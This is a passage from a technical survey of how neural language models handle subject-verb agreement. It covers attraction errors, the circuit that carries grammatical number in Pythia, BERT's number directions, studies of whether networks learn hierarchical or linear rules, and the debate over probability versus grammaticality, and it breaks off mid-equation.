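Spelling can mislead people too. The Russian word "polja" can mean "fields" or "of the field", and in a 2018 reading experiment, Natalia Slioussar found attraction from singular nouns that look plural in this way. In *Of Models and Men*, Bazhukov, Voloshina and colleagues (2024) gave her sentences to Russian BERT and GPT models. The models' results partly matched people's, GPT's more closely than BERT's, and preliminary results suggest that the noun's form also has an effect.

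### Attraction errors as evidence about structure

Attraction errors depend on sentence structure, as in the helicopter sentences described earlier, so linguists do not conclude from them that people lack syntax. Time pressure does not explain the errors, since Linzen and Leonard's participants still made them with unlimited time.

A model's errors are therefore most informative where structural and positional accounts make different predictions. One such case is the sentence about the president of the company, where GPT-2 matches people. However, the noun closer to the subject in the structure also comes earlier, so a bias towards earlier nouns would produce the same result. The results for "or" show that people also respond to word order, because on many analyses the two nouns joined by "or" are equally close to the verb in the structure.

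Attraction can also come from something much simpler than human sentence processing. Michaelov and Arnett followed small transformers through training, with ten differently initialised versions of each size from 14 to 410 million parameters. Between about 128 and 512 training steps, in the stage described earlier when the models became sensitive to the preceding noun, their accuracy on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is" dropped sharply. A model tested at this stage would make the classic human error.

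The likely reason is that transformers first learn how often single words occur, then which words follow each other, and only later use longer contexts. After "cabinets", a model that relies on pairs of neighbouring words will favour "are". The effect appeared later when the singular verb consisted of two tokens, which supports this explanation because the model had to look back further to connect the verb's ending to the noun. Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether the models relied strictly on neighbouring words or had a more general ability that improved with longer contexts. They studied only attractors in prepositional phrases.

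The same error could also come from a system that does represent structure. On one account of human attraction, a verb triggers a memory search for its subject, and the search sometimes returns another noun with matching features. Arehalli and Linzen mention research suggesting that attention in transformers suffers from similar interference.

People's failures on deeply nested clauses are often attributed to limited memory. The same explanation could cover any failure by a model, so it needs independent support. Chinchilla improved when given extra examples, even though its weights stayed the same, which provides some support. The LSTM's number units are evidence against the explanation. Lakretz and colleagues argue that a truly recursive mechanism would work the same way at every level of nesting and be limited only by its resources, but the LSTM uses one small group of units for the outer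 subject and a different, less reliable group for the inner one.

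## How Pythia transformers carry number from subject to verb

For a left-to-right transformer to choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", the information that "keys" is plural has to reach the position of "cabinet". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced how it gets there in Pythia, a family of openly released language models with copies saved at many points during training. They studied pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters, and ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m. They were looking for a circuit, a small set of the network's parts that accounts for most of the model's agreement behavior.

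### Counting pairs instead of sentences

The test sentences came in pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", which differ only in the number of the subject. A model gets credit for a pair only if it favours the right verb after both. The stricter score of Hu and colleagues uses the same rule, but here the second noun stays the same.

A model that always favours "is" gets one sentence of every pair right, so it scores 50% on sentences and 0% on pairs. A rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets the same scores, because both sentences of a pair end in the same noun.

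| Strategy | Sentences right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always favour the singular verb | 50% | 0% |
| Agree with the nearest noun | 50% | 0% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 25% |
| Agree with the first noun | 100% | 100% |

With scoring by pairs, a choice that ignores the subject earns no credit. But this scoring does not distinguish the hierarchical rule from a first-noun rule, because the subject is the first noun in these sentences.

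Up to step 512, all the models favoured singular verbs whatever the subject. Each got less than 2% of the pairs right, where ordinary scoring would have put them near 50%. By step 2,000 of 143,000, pythia-1b got 99.0% of pairs right and the median pythia-410m run got 96.9%. By the end of training, these scores had fallen slightly, to 94.8% and 91.7%. The remaining errors came from sentences where the other noun differed in number from the subject, which suggests attraction errors like those that Michaelov and Arnett saw early in training.

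### Necessity and sufficiency

To measure what each part of the network contributes, Yao and colleagues used the size of the model's preference as well as its accuracy. Let b be one sentence of a pair and s its partner, and let v_b and v_s be the verb forms that are right for each. The agreement gap is

G(b) = average of log [P(v_b | b) / P(v_s | b)].

In the fully trained pythia-1b, the natural-log ratio of the right verb form's probability to the wrong form's is 3.48, so the right form is typically about 32 times as probable. The same log ratio on the partner sentence, G(s), is −3.48.

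They then changed the internal values of a part C of the network in two ways. The first is an ablation that fixes C at its average value over many sentences, which removes any information about the particular subject:

necessity(C) = [G(b) − G(b with C at its average)] / G(b).

The second is an activation swap, which gives C the values it would have on the partner sentence:

sufficiency(C) = [G(b) − G(b with C from s)] / [G(b) − G(s)].

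Necessity is 100% if the ablation eliminates the preference. Sufficiency is 100% if the swap has the same effect as replacing "guard" with "guards" in the sentence.

The final circuit of pythia-1b has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ablating it reduced the gap to 0.76, and swapping it reversed the gap to −2.29:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

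These figures are shares of the gap, not accuracies. With the whole circuit ablated, the right verb form was still about twice as probable as the wrong one on average, so some information about the subject's number reaches the verb by other routes.

### The path from subject to verb

Each of pythia-1b's 16 layers has eight attention heads, which can copy information from one word's position to another, and 8,192 neurons, which process each position separately. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons by multiplying each one's activation by the effect of a tiny change in it on the agreement gap. This ranking only gives candidates, so they tested those by ablation and swapping. They added a few neurons found by another method, for a total of 21, then dropped three whose removal made almost no difference. They acknowledge that this involved judgment calls and that a smaller or better circuit may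 exist.

Ten of the 18 neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12 (counting from 0). All ten respond to plural nouns and none to singular nouns. One neuron in layer 5, for example, had an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that are not nouns. At this stage, the network therefore seems to mark the plural and represent the singular by the absence of that mark. The LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, by contrast, had one unit for singular and one for plural.

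Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion about the even smaller pythia-70m. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a hidden state as a short list of active features from a large learned dictionary. Removing plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural verbs. Singular features had much less effect. They report similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

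The ten neurons probably strengthen the plural signal rather than create it. Yao and colleagues left layer 0's neurons out of the circuit because averaging them at the subject disrupted predictions far more than averaging layer 5's, which had almost no effect. They take this as a sign that layer 0 first detects whether the noun is plural.

Head 7 of layer 13 then carries the subject's number to the last word before the verb. Ablating this head alone reduced the gap from 3.48 to 1.15. The head's output at that position is 256-dimensional, and a single direction in this output accounts for the head's entire effect on agreement. Ablating or swapping the rest of the output left the gap slightly larger than before.

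The other eight neurons act at the last word, in layers 14 and 15. One is active only after plural subjects, and it raises the probability of "are", "were" and "have" and lowers that of "is", "was" and "has". Two others do the opposite after singular subjects. The remaining five work against the correct form, and ablating all five made the gap about 25% larger.

For comparison, Yao and colleagues ablated the head together with every neuron in the same layers at the same two positions. This involved about 6,000 times as many neurons, but necessity rose only from 78% to 83% and sufficiency from 83% to 88%.

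### Other sentences

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, so other constructions are a fair test of whether it generalizes.

| Test sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
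| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | The walls of the nave | 73% | 82% |

The relative clauses are simpler than those in Marvin and Linzen's test. Their verbs are in the past tense, so only the main verb has to show agreement, and the noun inside the clause is always singular.

Sufficiency hardly changed when Yao and colleagues tested 13 new subject nouns (82%) or 36 new verbs (85%), and it stayed above 80% when they added adjectives or an opening phrase. It fell to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The full model still handled these sentences well, with an agreement gap of 3.70, so it must have used neurons outside the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons work only when the verb comes straight after a noun phrase.

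Circuit values from simple inputs like "The guard" also worked poorly in longer ones. Their sufficiency was 53 to 59%, compared with 85 to 93% for values transferred from longer inputs to simple ones.

### Reorganisation after the model has learned

Pythia-1b had learned agreement by step 2,000, but the parts of the model responsible for it kept changing. The second column of the table is an estimate of how many neurons at the subject are needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. The last two columns show the lower of the two measures for the attention head that was most important early on and for the head that replaced it.

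| Training step | Neurons at the subject | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 67% |

The smaller sets of neurons were mostly subsets of the larger ones. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. As the second head took over, neurons that had worked with the first came to work with the second.

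Something similar happened in pythia-410m. The median number of neurons fell from about 470 at step 2,000 to about 20 at the end. The most important head changed in six of the ten runs, sometimes to an earlier layer and sometimes to a later one. In two runs training went wrong for a time, and the number of neurons jumped. In one of these it rose from 35 to 255, and only one neuron was in both sets.

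Comparing likelihoods would not have revealed these changes, because the models' accuracy barely moved. The changes also mean that a claim about which head carries number holds for one copy of a model at one point in training. Yao and colleagues' only explanation is a conjecture that the early, diffuse circuit serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

The small size of the final circuit may not be typical either. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) compared five sizes of GPT-2 in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* and found that agreement was distributed over more neurons and layers in the larger models.

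### One direction, several routes

The single direction in pythia-1b's head fits earlier evidence that transformers store number linearly, so that moving a hidden state along a few fixed directions changes it from singular to plural. Hao and Linzen tested this in BERT by flipping the number where others had erased it. They trained a series of linear probes to find up to eight directions b₁ … b_k that separate singular from plural subjects, and replaced each state h with

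h′ = h − α[(h · b₁)b₁ + … + (h · b_k)b_k].

Setting α = 1 erases number, and setting α = 2 produces the state's mirror image, which should represent the opposite number. The effect was strongest with α = 5, which pushes the state well past the mirror image.

Before the change, BERT chose the right form of "be" in 91.7% of sentences. Changing all positions at layer 8 made it choose the wrong form in 84.6%. Erasure can only bring a model down to guessing, so this reversal is much stronger evidence that the directions encode number and that BERT uses them. The change did not simply damage the network, because it left BERT's predictions of words other than nouns and verbs intact. A change along eight random directions made BERT's perplexity on those words about 53 times as high.

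*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies a single direction for grammatical number in larger models too, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Its estimate of that direction settles after only 64 example sentences.

Where the number is stored depends on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular. Flipping the number at that word alone, in any layer up to layer 6, made BERT wrong almost every time. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular, and flipping the number at "author" had no effect.

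The subject's number also reaches the verb indirectly. When Lasri and colleagues blocked BERT's attention from the verb's position to the subject, accuracy on the 2016 Wikipedia sentences fell by only about 10 points. Blocking attention to the subject from every word lowered it by up to 40 points, so much of the information passes through other words first. Pythia-1b's main head likewise gets the subject's number partly from the preposition. The link to the preposition contributed about half as much as the link to the subject, and the 18-neuron circuit leaves out the neurons at the preposition.

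A network that learns only agreement can rely on a single attention link from the verb to the subject. In the two-layer transformer of Sharma and colleagues, blocking this link reduced accuracy to about 50% in three of four training runs. In the fourth run, the model used both layers, and blocking the link in both had the same effect.

Transformers may also treat subjects next to the verb differently from subjects separated from it. Finlayson and colleagues gave one neuron at a time the value it would have if the subject had the opposite number, and measured the effect on the verb. When subject and verb were adjacent, as in "The athlete confuses", the effect of the most important neurons in GPT-2 grew all the way to the top layers. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effect peaked in the upper-middle layers and vanished at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same two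 patterns. XLNet, which was trained to predict words in many different orders, showed only the second pattern.

Pythia seems to make a similar distinction, which would explain why circuit values from "The guard" transferred poorly to longer sentences. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in pythia-70m that affects the verb only if other words separate it from the subject.

### Units shared by several kinds of agreement

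A network with a general mechanism for agreement should use the same parts for "these guards" and "the guards hurt themselves" as it does for subjects and verbs. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues tested this on seven models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (December 2025). For each BLiMP construction, they selected the 1% of units whose activation at the end of the sentence differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical versions.

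Two subject-verb constructions shared 40% of these units on average. Constructions from different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23%, while agreement and non-agreement constructions shared only 6 to 8%. Randomly selected sets of units would share about 1%. In Gemma 3, languages with more similar grammar also shared more of their subject-verb units.

The case for a specifically grammatical mechanism is weaker than it appears from these figures. As a control, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but leaves the grammar intact. The units that responded to this substitution had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement.

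Switching off the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points across all constructions, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The drop ranged from under 1 point in DeepSeek's model to 21 points in Gemma 3. Because the method compares whole sentences, some of the selected units may only respond to an error once the verb has appeared, whereas the Pythia circuit helps choose the verb.

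Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used a different method on GPT-2 and got a different answer. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, they found very little overlap between the parts of the model that compute a subject's number and those that compute the number of the noun a pronoun refers to. They also found no single circuit whose removal did much harm to subject-verb agreement, and suggest that several circuits may do the same job.

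### What picks out the subject

The Pythia circuit explains how number moves from one position to another, but it explains much less about why the model takes number from the subject. The ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns in general, so they should also respond to "doctors" in "The guard near the doctors". Finding the subject therefore depends mostly on the attention head, which has to give more weight to "guard" than to "doctors".

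A head's attention weights determine which words it reads, and a separate computation determines what it copies from them. The single direction that Yao and colleagues found concerns the copying, and they do not analyse why the subject gets its attention weight. Their swaps show only where the subject's number goes, and cannot show how well the head ignores the other noun, because that noun is the same in both sentences of a pair.

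One variation counts against simple positional rules. In "At the office, the guard near the doctors", the subject is neither the first noun nor the one nearest the verb. A model that followed either of those nouns would make the same choice for "guard" and "guards", so its agreement gap would average about zero. The measured gap was 4.33, and the circuit's sufficiency was 85%.

However, a rule such as "agree with the first noun that does not follow a preposition" would work on every template they used. Nested clauses would be a harder test, because that rule would pick the wrong subject for the inner verb.

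*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) identifies features for the number of nouns and for the prepositions and relative pronouns that open the intervening phrase. The circuits for agreement across a prepositional phrase and across a relative clause shared over 85% of their features, many of which detected both kinds of phrase. Detecting these phrases is closer to the structural part of the task, but a network could use a feature that marks "near" or "that" either to analyze the grammar or to skip the next noun.

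In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed how BERT represents relative clauses and measured the effect on agreement. A model that misplaces the boundary of the clause will often make a verb agree with the wrong subject. Their intervention affected BERT's choices, but by no more than 35 points according to Hao and Linzen, far less than flipping number directly did.

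Pythia-70m also has a feature that distinguishes between the two subjects. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that switching it on before the main verb made the model strongly favour plural verbs, even though in ordinary sentences the feature follows the number of the embedded subject and does not affect the choice of main verb. Forcing a feature to an artificial value can make it look more important than it is. The swaps in pythia-1b avoid this problem because they only insert values that the network produces on the partner sentence.

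*Derivational Probing* (2025) finds that a probe can read phrases such as the subject from BERT's lower layers, but can read the links between the main verb and its dependents only from higher ones. These links appear at different layers in sentences where BERT gets agreement right and sentences where it gets agreement wrong. This comparison is fragile for the smaller BERT model, which failed on only 16 of 1,000 sentences. Because the study relies on a probe, it does not establish that BERT uses this syntactic structure.

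A test of which noun a model treats as the subject need not involve number. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) uses 48 sentences like "The flower by the bed is", where both nouns are singular, so the verb form doesn't show which one the model treats as the subject. The next word does show this, because "blooming" fits only the flower and "made" fits only the bed. The study applies this test to GPT-2 heads whose largest attention weight at a verb tends to fall on its subject. The same sentences could show whether head 7 of layer 13 in pythia-1b affects which noun the model takes as the subject, or only passes on the subject's number.

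## Training data that fit both a linear and a hierarchical rule

Ordinary text contains sentences that fit the hierarchical rule but not the linear one, such as those with an attractor right before the verb. If a network trained on such text handles attractors correctly, it has learned the hierarchical rule, or something close to it, from examples of that rule. Its score doesn't show which rule it would have learned from text that fit both.

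To test which rule a network learns, an experimenter removes every sentence on which the rules disagree from the training data, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", and keeps sentences like "The key is on the table". The experimenter then tests the network on sentences of the kind removed. Since the training data fit both rules equally well, whichever rule the network follows has to come from its design, its starting weights and the way it learns.

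The design is modelled on Chomsky's argument about how children learn grammar. He claimed that children rarely hear the sentences that would distinguish a structural rule from a linear one, yet they all learn the structural rule, so they must favour such rules from the start. Other linguists dispute that these sentences are so rare.

### What a recurrent network can represent

A network that follows the linear rule in such a test might be unable to represent the hierarchical one. For recurrent networks, a proof rules out the most obvious reason, a lack of memory. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, studied strings of nested brackets. Each closing bracket must match the type of the last bracket still open, much as each verb in a nested clause must match the last subject that still lacks a verb. They allowed k types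 of bracket and limited the number open at once to m, because people rarely nest clauses more than three deep.

They proved that an LSTM can generate exactly these strings with

3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m

hidden units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 100,000 bracket types and a depth of three, that is 3 × 3 × 17 − 3 = 150 units. A construction that gives every combination of open brackets its own unit would need about 10²⁰. With only two types, which could stand for singular and plural, the formula gives six units.

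No recurrent network could do this with much less memory. With m brackets open, a network must distinguish kᵐ possible combinations, which matches Chomsky's count of 2ᵐ when k is 2. If each of d units stores p bits, the network has 2ᵖᵈ states, so 2ᵖᵈ must be at least kᵐ.

Hewitt and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so their proof shows only what a network can express, not what it learns. In a small additional experiment, LSTMs of about the predicted sizes learned the bracket languages well from examples. Neither result tests whether a network would learn a linear or a hierarchical rule when both fit the data, because no linear rule works for these languages.

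### Changing a verb from past to present

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on data that fit both a linear and a hierarchical rule. The networks read a past-tense sentence and an instruction to either repeat it or put it in the present tense. English past-tense verbs like "swam" have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the network has to infer the verb's number from the nouns. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will write "swim".

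The sentences came from an artificial grammar with 75 words. In training, the subject and the noun nearest the verb always required the same verb form. Each model had one network that read the input and another that wrote the output. McCoy and colleagues tried simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, with and without attention to the input words, and trained 100 copies of each. The table gives the median results for some of them.

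| Network | Whole sentence right, ordinary test | Main verb right where the rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, no attention | 90% | 4% |
| LSTM, no attention | 96% | 4% |
| LSTM, attention by content | 100% | 0% |
| LSTM with memory designed for nested phrases | 95% | 5% |
| Tree-structured GRU with correct parses | 96% | 94% |

Every network that processed the words in sequence and had learned the task almost always made the verb agree with the nearest noun. The fourth network in the table did the same, although its designers had restricted how its memory changes in the hope that it would discover phrases by itself. The tree-structured network, which combined words into phrases according to the correct analysis of each sentence, made the verb agree with the subject.

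McCoy and colleagues also trained GRUs on data that included sentences that distinguish the two rules. The sequential GRU then got 91% of main verbs right and the tree-structured one 99%, whether the data supported the subject rule or the nearest-noun rule. Both kinds of network could therefore learn either the hierarchical or the linear rule.

Two further controls separated the effect of the network's structure from that of the grammatical information it received. A tree-structured GRU that grouped the words of every sentence in the same fixed way, regardless of grammar, got 7% of main verbs right. A sequential GRU that received the correct phrases as brackets among the words got 0%. Kuncoro and colleagues had likewise found that phrase markers did not help a plain LSTM on sentences with several attractors. But the successful network received the correct tree for the sentence it was writing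 as well as for the one it had read. A child would need a source for such trees, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that intonation and meaning could provide them.

Results on a single task can be misleading about which rule a network tends to learn. When turning statements into questions, a GRU and a simple recurrent network, each with a particular kind of attention, usually moved the structurally correct verb (78% and 64%), but both scored 0% on tense. Accuracy on questions also depended on chance, ranging from 17% to 90% across copies of that simple recurrent network with different starting weights and orders of training examples.

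Agreement in the training data for one task could determine which rule a network learned for another. When a GRU learned both tasks and only the question data distinguished the linear rule from the hierarchical one, it got 17% of the main verbs right on the tense task. When the tense sentences used "do" and "does", as the question sentences did, it got 99% right. This is probably because the question data included sentences for the network to copy, such as "my zebras by the yak do read", in which the verb agrees with "zebras" and not with the nearer noun "yak". The network therefore probably improved because its training data already showed the correct agreement, not because it applied a rule learned from questions to tense.

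### Networks with a built-in stack

A stack suits nested structure because the last item added is the first removed. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, built stacks into small networks of about 200,000 parameters. The networks learn when to add and remove items without being given parses. In the simpler of the two designs, the stack holds a weighted blend of the results of adding an item, removing one and doing nothing. The other design, called nondeterministic, tracks all possible sequences of these steps, so the network does not have to commit to one analysis halfway through a sentence.

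Only the transformers learned to handle the ordinary test sentences on all tasks. On the tense task with "do", the LSTM reproduced 1% of them. The next table shows how often each transformer's main verb matched the subject or the nearest noun when the two differed in number, averaged over five runs.

| Transformer | "Do" or "does": subject / nearest noun | Ordinary verb endings: subject / nearest noun |
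|---|---|---|
| No stack | 14.5% / 85.4% | 8.6% / 91.2% |
| Simpler stack in one layer | 37.0% / 63.0% | 4.8% / 94.7% |
| Nondeterministic stack in one layer | 47.6% / 52.3% | 6.2% / 93.7% |
| Nondeterministic stack in two layers | 16.7% / 83.1% | 10.1% / 89.7% |

The best stack brought the transformer close to an even split when the network had to learn only two present-tense forms, "do" and "does". With ordinary endings, the stacks made almost no difference. The stack helped more with questions, where the transformer with one nondeterministic stack produced the whole question correctly in 32% of cases that required the structural rule. Most earlier networks had scored close to 0%.

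Whether a plain transformer prefers the linear rule also depends on how long it trains. DuSell and Cotterell list approximate results from three other groups that kept training transformers long after their accuracy on ordinary sentences had stopped improving. On the tense task with ordinary endings, those transformers followed the subject in roughly 75 to 84% of cases. They would have been classed as linear if tested at the usual stopping point.

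### The deciding sentences in another language

These experiments used tiny vocabularies and artificial sentences. Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the same design to Wikipedia text and tested whether a model's preference for the hierarchical rule could transfer from one language to another. They trained models with the size and architecture of the smallest GPT-2 on 50 million tokens of a first language, then on 50 million tokens of English without the sentences that distinguish the two rules.

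The researchers used an automatic parser to remove every English sentence with a noun between the subject and verb, whether or not its number matched the subject's, and every English sentence with an embedded clause. In one condition, they filtered the first language the same way. In the other, half of the first-language text consisted of sentences with both an intervening noun and an embedded clause. The difference in English accuracy between the two conditions measures what the model carried over from the first language.

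The main test was a set of 50,400 English template pairs, on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. The last two columns show results from repeating the experiment with fewer tokens in common between the two stages of training.

| First language | Accuracy without deciding sentences | Accuracy with them | Gain in points | Gain, 1,000 shared tokens | Gain, no shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% | 5.45 | 5.76 | 0.79 |
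| German | 52.8% | 54.5% | 1.68 | 2.69 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% | 1.04 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% | 0.53 | 0.13 | −0.26 |

The gains follow the expected order. German resembles English in how nouns can separate a subject from its verb, Russian has freer word order, and Japanese has very few agreement constructions of this kind. All the gains are small, even though the first-language data contained far more sentences that distinguish the two rules than normal text does. In a statistical analysis of all 72 trained models, the gains from English and German were distinguishable from zero when the vocabulary overlapped, but those from Japanese were not. On the 130 English pairs with attractors from MultiBLiMP, only the gain from English was distinguishable from zero.

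To remove the overlap, Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced every token in the second stage with a new symbol that had an untrained vector. Even when both stages were English, "the" became a different symbol. The grammar stayed the same, but the gain nearly vanished. They froze the transformer's layers during the second stage, so the model had to learn vectors for the new symbols that fitted what those layers already did. The frozen network that learned "wug" and "wugs" probably had an easier task, because every other word in the sentences kept its old vector.

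With 1,000 tokens shared between the two vocabularies, the gain from English returned in full by the end of training. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this a minimal bridge, but the shared tokens made up 60% of the running English text.

The accuracies near 50% are harder to interpret than those of McCoy and colleagues. In 22% of the template pairs, the verb is inside an object relative clause, where the nearest-noun rule gives the correct answer. As with Marvin and Linzen's LSTM, an average near 50% could therefore result from a consistent strategy. The training data without sentences that distinguish the two rules also contained almost no relative clauses or subjects with a phrase attached, so some of the models' errors may come from unfamiliar constructions rather than a linear rule.

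### When particular subjects go with particular verbs

The training data in these experiments was not designed to favour either rule, but the way words occur together can favour one. In "The dog on the couch barks", a learner that has often encountered "dog" with "barks" and seldom "couch" with "barks" has a reason to connect the verb with the first noun. *Collocational bootstrapping* tests whether such patterns are enough for a network to learn the subject rule.

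The study uses 40 nouns and 40 verbs, each with a singular and a plural form, and sentences with up to two prepositional phrases, such as "by the swimmer the singer by the dancer sings". All the nouns in a training sentence have the same number. The data therefore fit three rules, which are to agree with the subject, with the most recent noun or with the first noun. For each verb, the experimenters put 30 nouns in order and chose the subject in rank r with a probability proportional to

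1/r^α.

At α = 0, all 30 nouns are equally likely, at about 3% each. At α = 1.4, the formula gives the most common subject a probability of about 41%, and at α = 3 about 83%. The nouns in the prepositional phrases came from the same 30 with equal probability, so only the subject position carried information about the verb. The experimenters reserved each verb's other ten nouns to test new pairings.

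The experimenters trained ten small two-layer transformers for each of 32 values of α on datasets of 12,000 sentences. All test sentences had one prepositional phrase before the subject and one after it.

| Test sentences | Low α (varied subjects) | α about 1.4 | High α (predictable subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nouns match, familiar pairing | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| All nouns match, new pairing | high | high | falls |
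| Other nouns differ from subject, familiar pairing | poor | high | approaches 100% |
| Other nouns differ from subject, new pairing | poor | near-perfect | poor |

With varied subjects, the transformers could not tell which noun went with the verb, so they did badly when the nouns differed in number. With very predictable subjects, they learned the familiar pairs and failed on new ones. With moderately predictable subjects, they chose the verb form that agrees with the subject, although no training sentence had contradicted the other two rules. Ordinary transformers can thus learn the subject rule without a parse, a stack, or training sentences that rule out the alternatives, if the word combinations in the training data favor that rule.

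However, a rule of ignoring any noun that follows a preposition would also pass every test, as it would with the sentences used to find the Pythia circuit.

The study also measured how predictable subjects are in speech to children. In 4.7 million utterances by adults, the best-fitting α for the 100 most common verbs was 1.43, close to the value at which the transformers did best. The experimenters interpret this match cautiously because the artificial sentences have a tiny vocabulary and many more prepositional phrases than speech does. They also note that children, and networks trained on speech to children, still make attraction errors.

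### Reading high scores on ordinary text

In most of these experiments, networks without a built-in parse tended to learn the linear rule or no rule. An architectural preference for hierarchy therefore cannot explain the near-perfect English scores of large transformers, which depend on their training data. In the debate over innateness, a network that learns agreement from Wikipedia is evidence that the hierarchical rule can be learned from text containing sentences that distinguish it from the linear one, but tells us little about learners who never encounter such sentences.

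Removing one construction from ordinary text, however, usually does limited harm. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that removes, for example, every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, trains one model on the remaining text and another on all of it, and compares their judgments. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that such filtering has generally had modest effects across 15 grammatical constructions. A filter that targets prepositional phrases leaves sentences with relative clauses in the text, so the model can still learn from examples where other words separate the subject from its verb. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed both kinds of sentence, which left their models much less to learn from.

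Dai and colleagues looked for training sentences that help a small transformer learn a construction without being direct examples of it. For each construction, they estimated how strongly every training sentence supported the model's correct choices, excluded the direct examples, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. Models retrained without these sentences lost more accuracy than models retrained without random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was 12 points, and the loss was greater for all 15 constructions, two of which test agreement past a distracting noun. The influential sentences often shared part of the tested construction's structure.

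Researchers still disagree about how much models can learn from this kind of indirect evidence. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the filtering results with a 2024 experiment by Miyu Oba and colleagues, who inserted invented words into the training text. Models learned which reflexive pronoun went with a new word from sentences like "⟨word⟩ loves herself", but failed when the only evidence was a sentence like "⟨word⟩ helping the child loves herself", where another noun comes between the new word and the pronoun.

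A model's average score is least informative about constructions that are rare in its training text, because its own preference for a linear or hierarchical rule can affect its choices most there. The long nested clauses on which GPT-2 scored below chance may be an example, although its bias towards plural verbs could also explain those errors.

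## Classifying whole sentences: probes against string probability

Most agreement experiments since 2016 score a model by comparing probabilities. Some linguists object that this cannot measure grammatical knowledge, because an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" breaks the agreement rule, but it is almost certainly more likely to occur than a grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to go into its keyhole. The ungrammatical sentence is short, its meaning is ordinary, and people often make this error, whereas hardly anyone will ever need to say the other.

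### The case against probability

Chomsky raised this objection in *Syntactic Structures* (1957) with his sentence about colorless green ideas. He predicted that if strings were ranked by how closely they statistically approximate English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be "scattered throughout the list". In 2023 the linguist Roni Katzir applied the argument to large language models. He wrote that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to them, and that this makes them poor theories of human grammar.

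In 2024 Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther also rejected minimal pairs, which are supposed to avoid the problem. They argued that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second version of it, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people. They also argued that if probability measured grammaticality, grammatical sentences should fall above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

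In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested eight models. They compared the probabilities of grammatical sentences with those of rarer grammatical sentences, ungrammatical sentences, and sentences that are odd in meaning or in context. They concluded that probability is not a reliable proxy for grammaticality, and that differences in probability alone do not show how a model represents syntax.

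### Message and error

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, agree that no threshold will work, but they argue that this is no evidence against a model's grammar. They describe text as the result of two steps. A writer has a message m, and then puts it into words either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is

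P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m),

where the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording and that errors usually produce something close to it.

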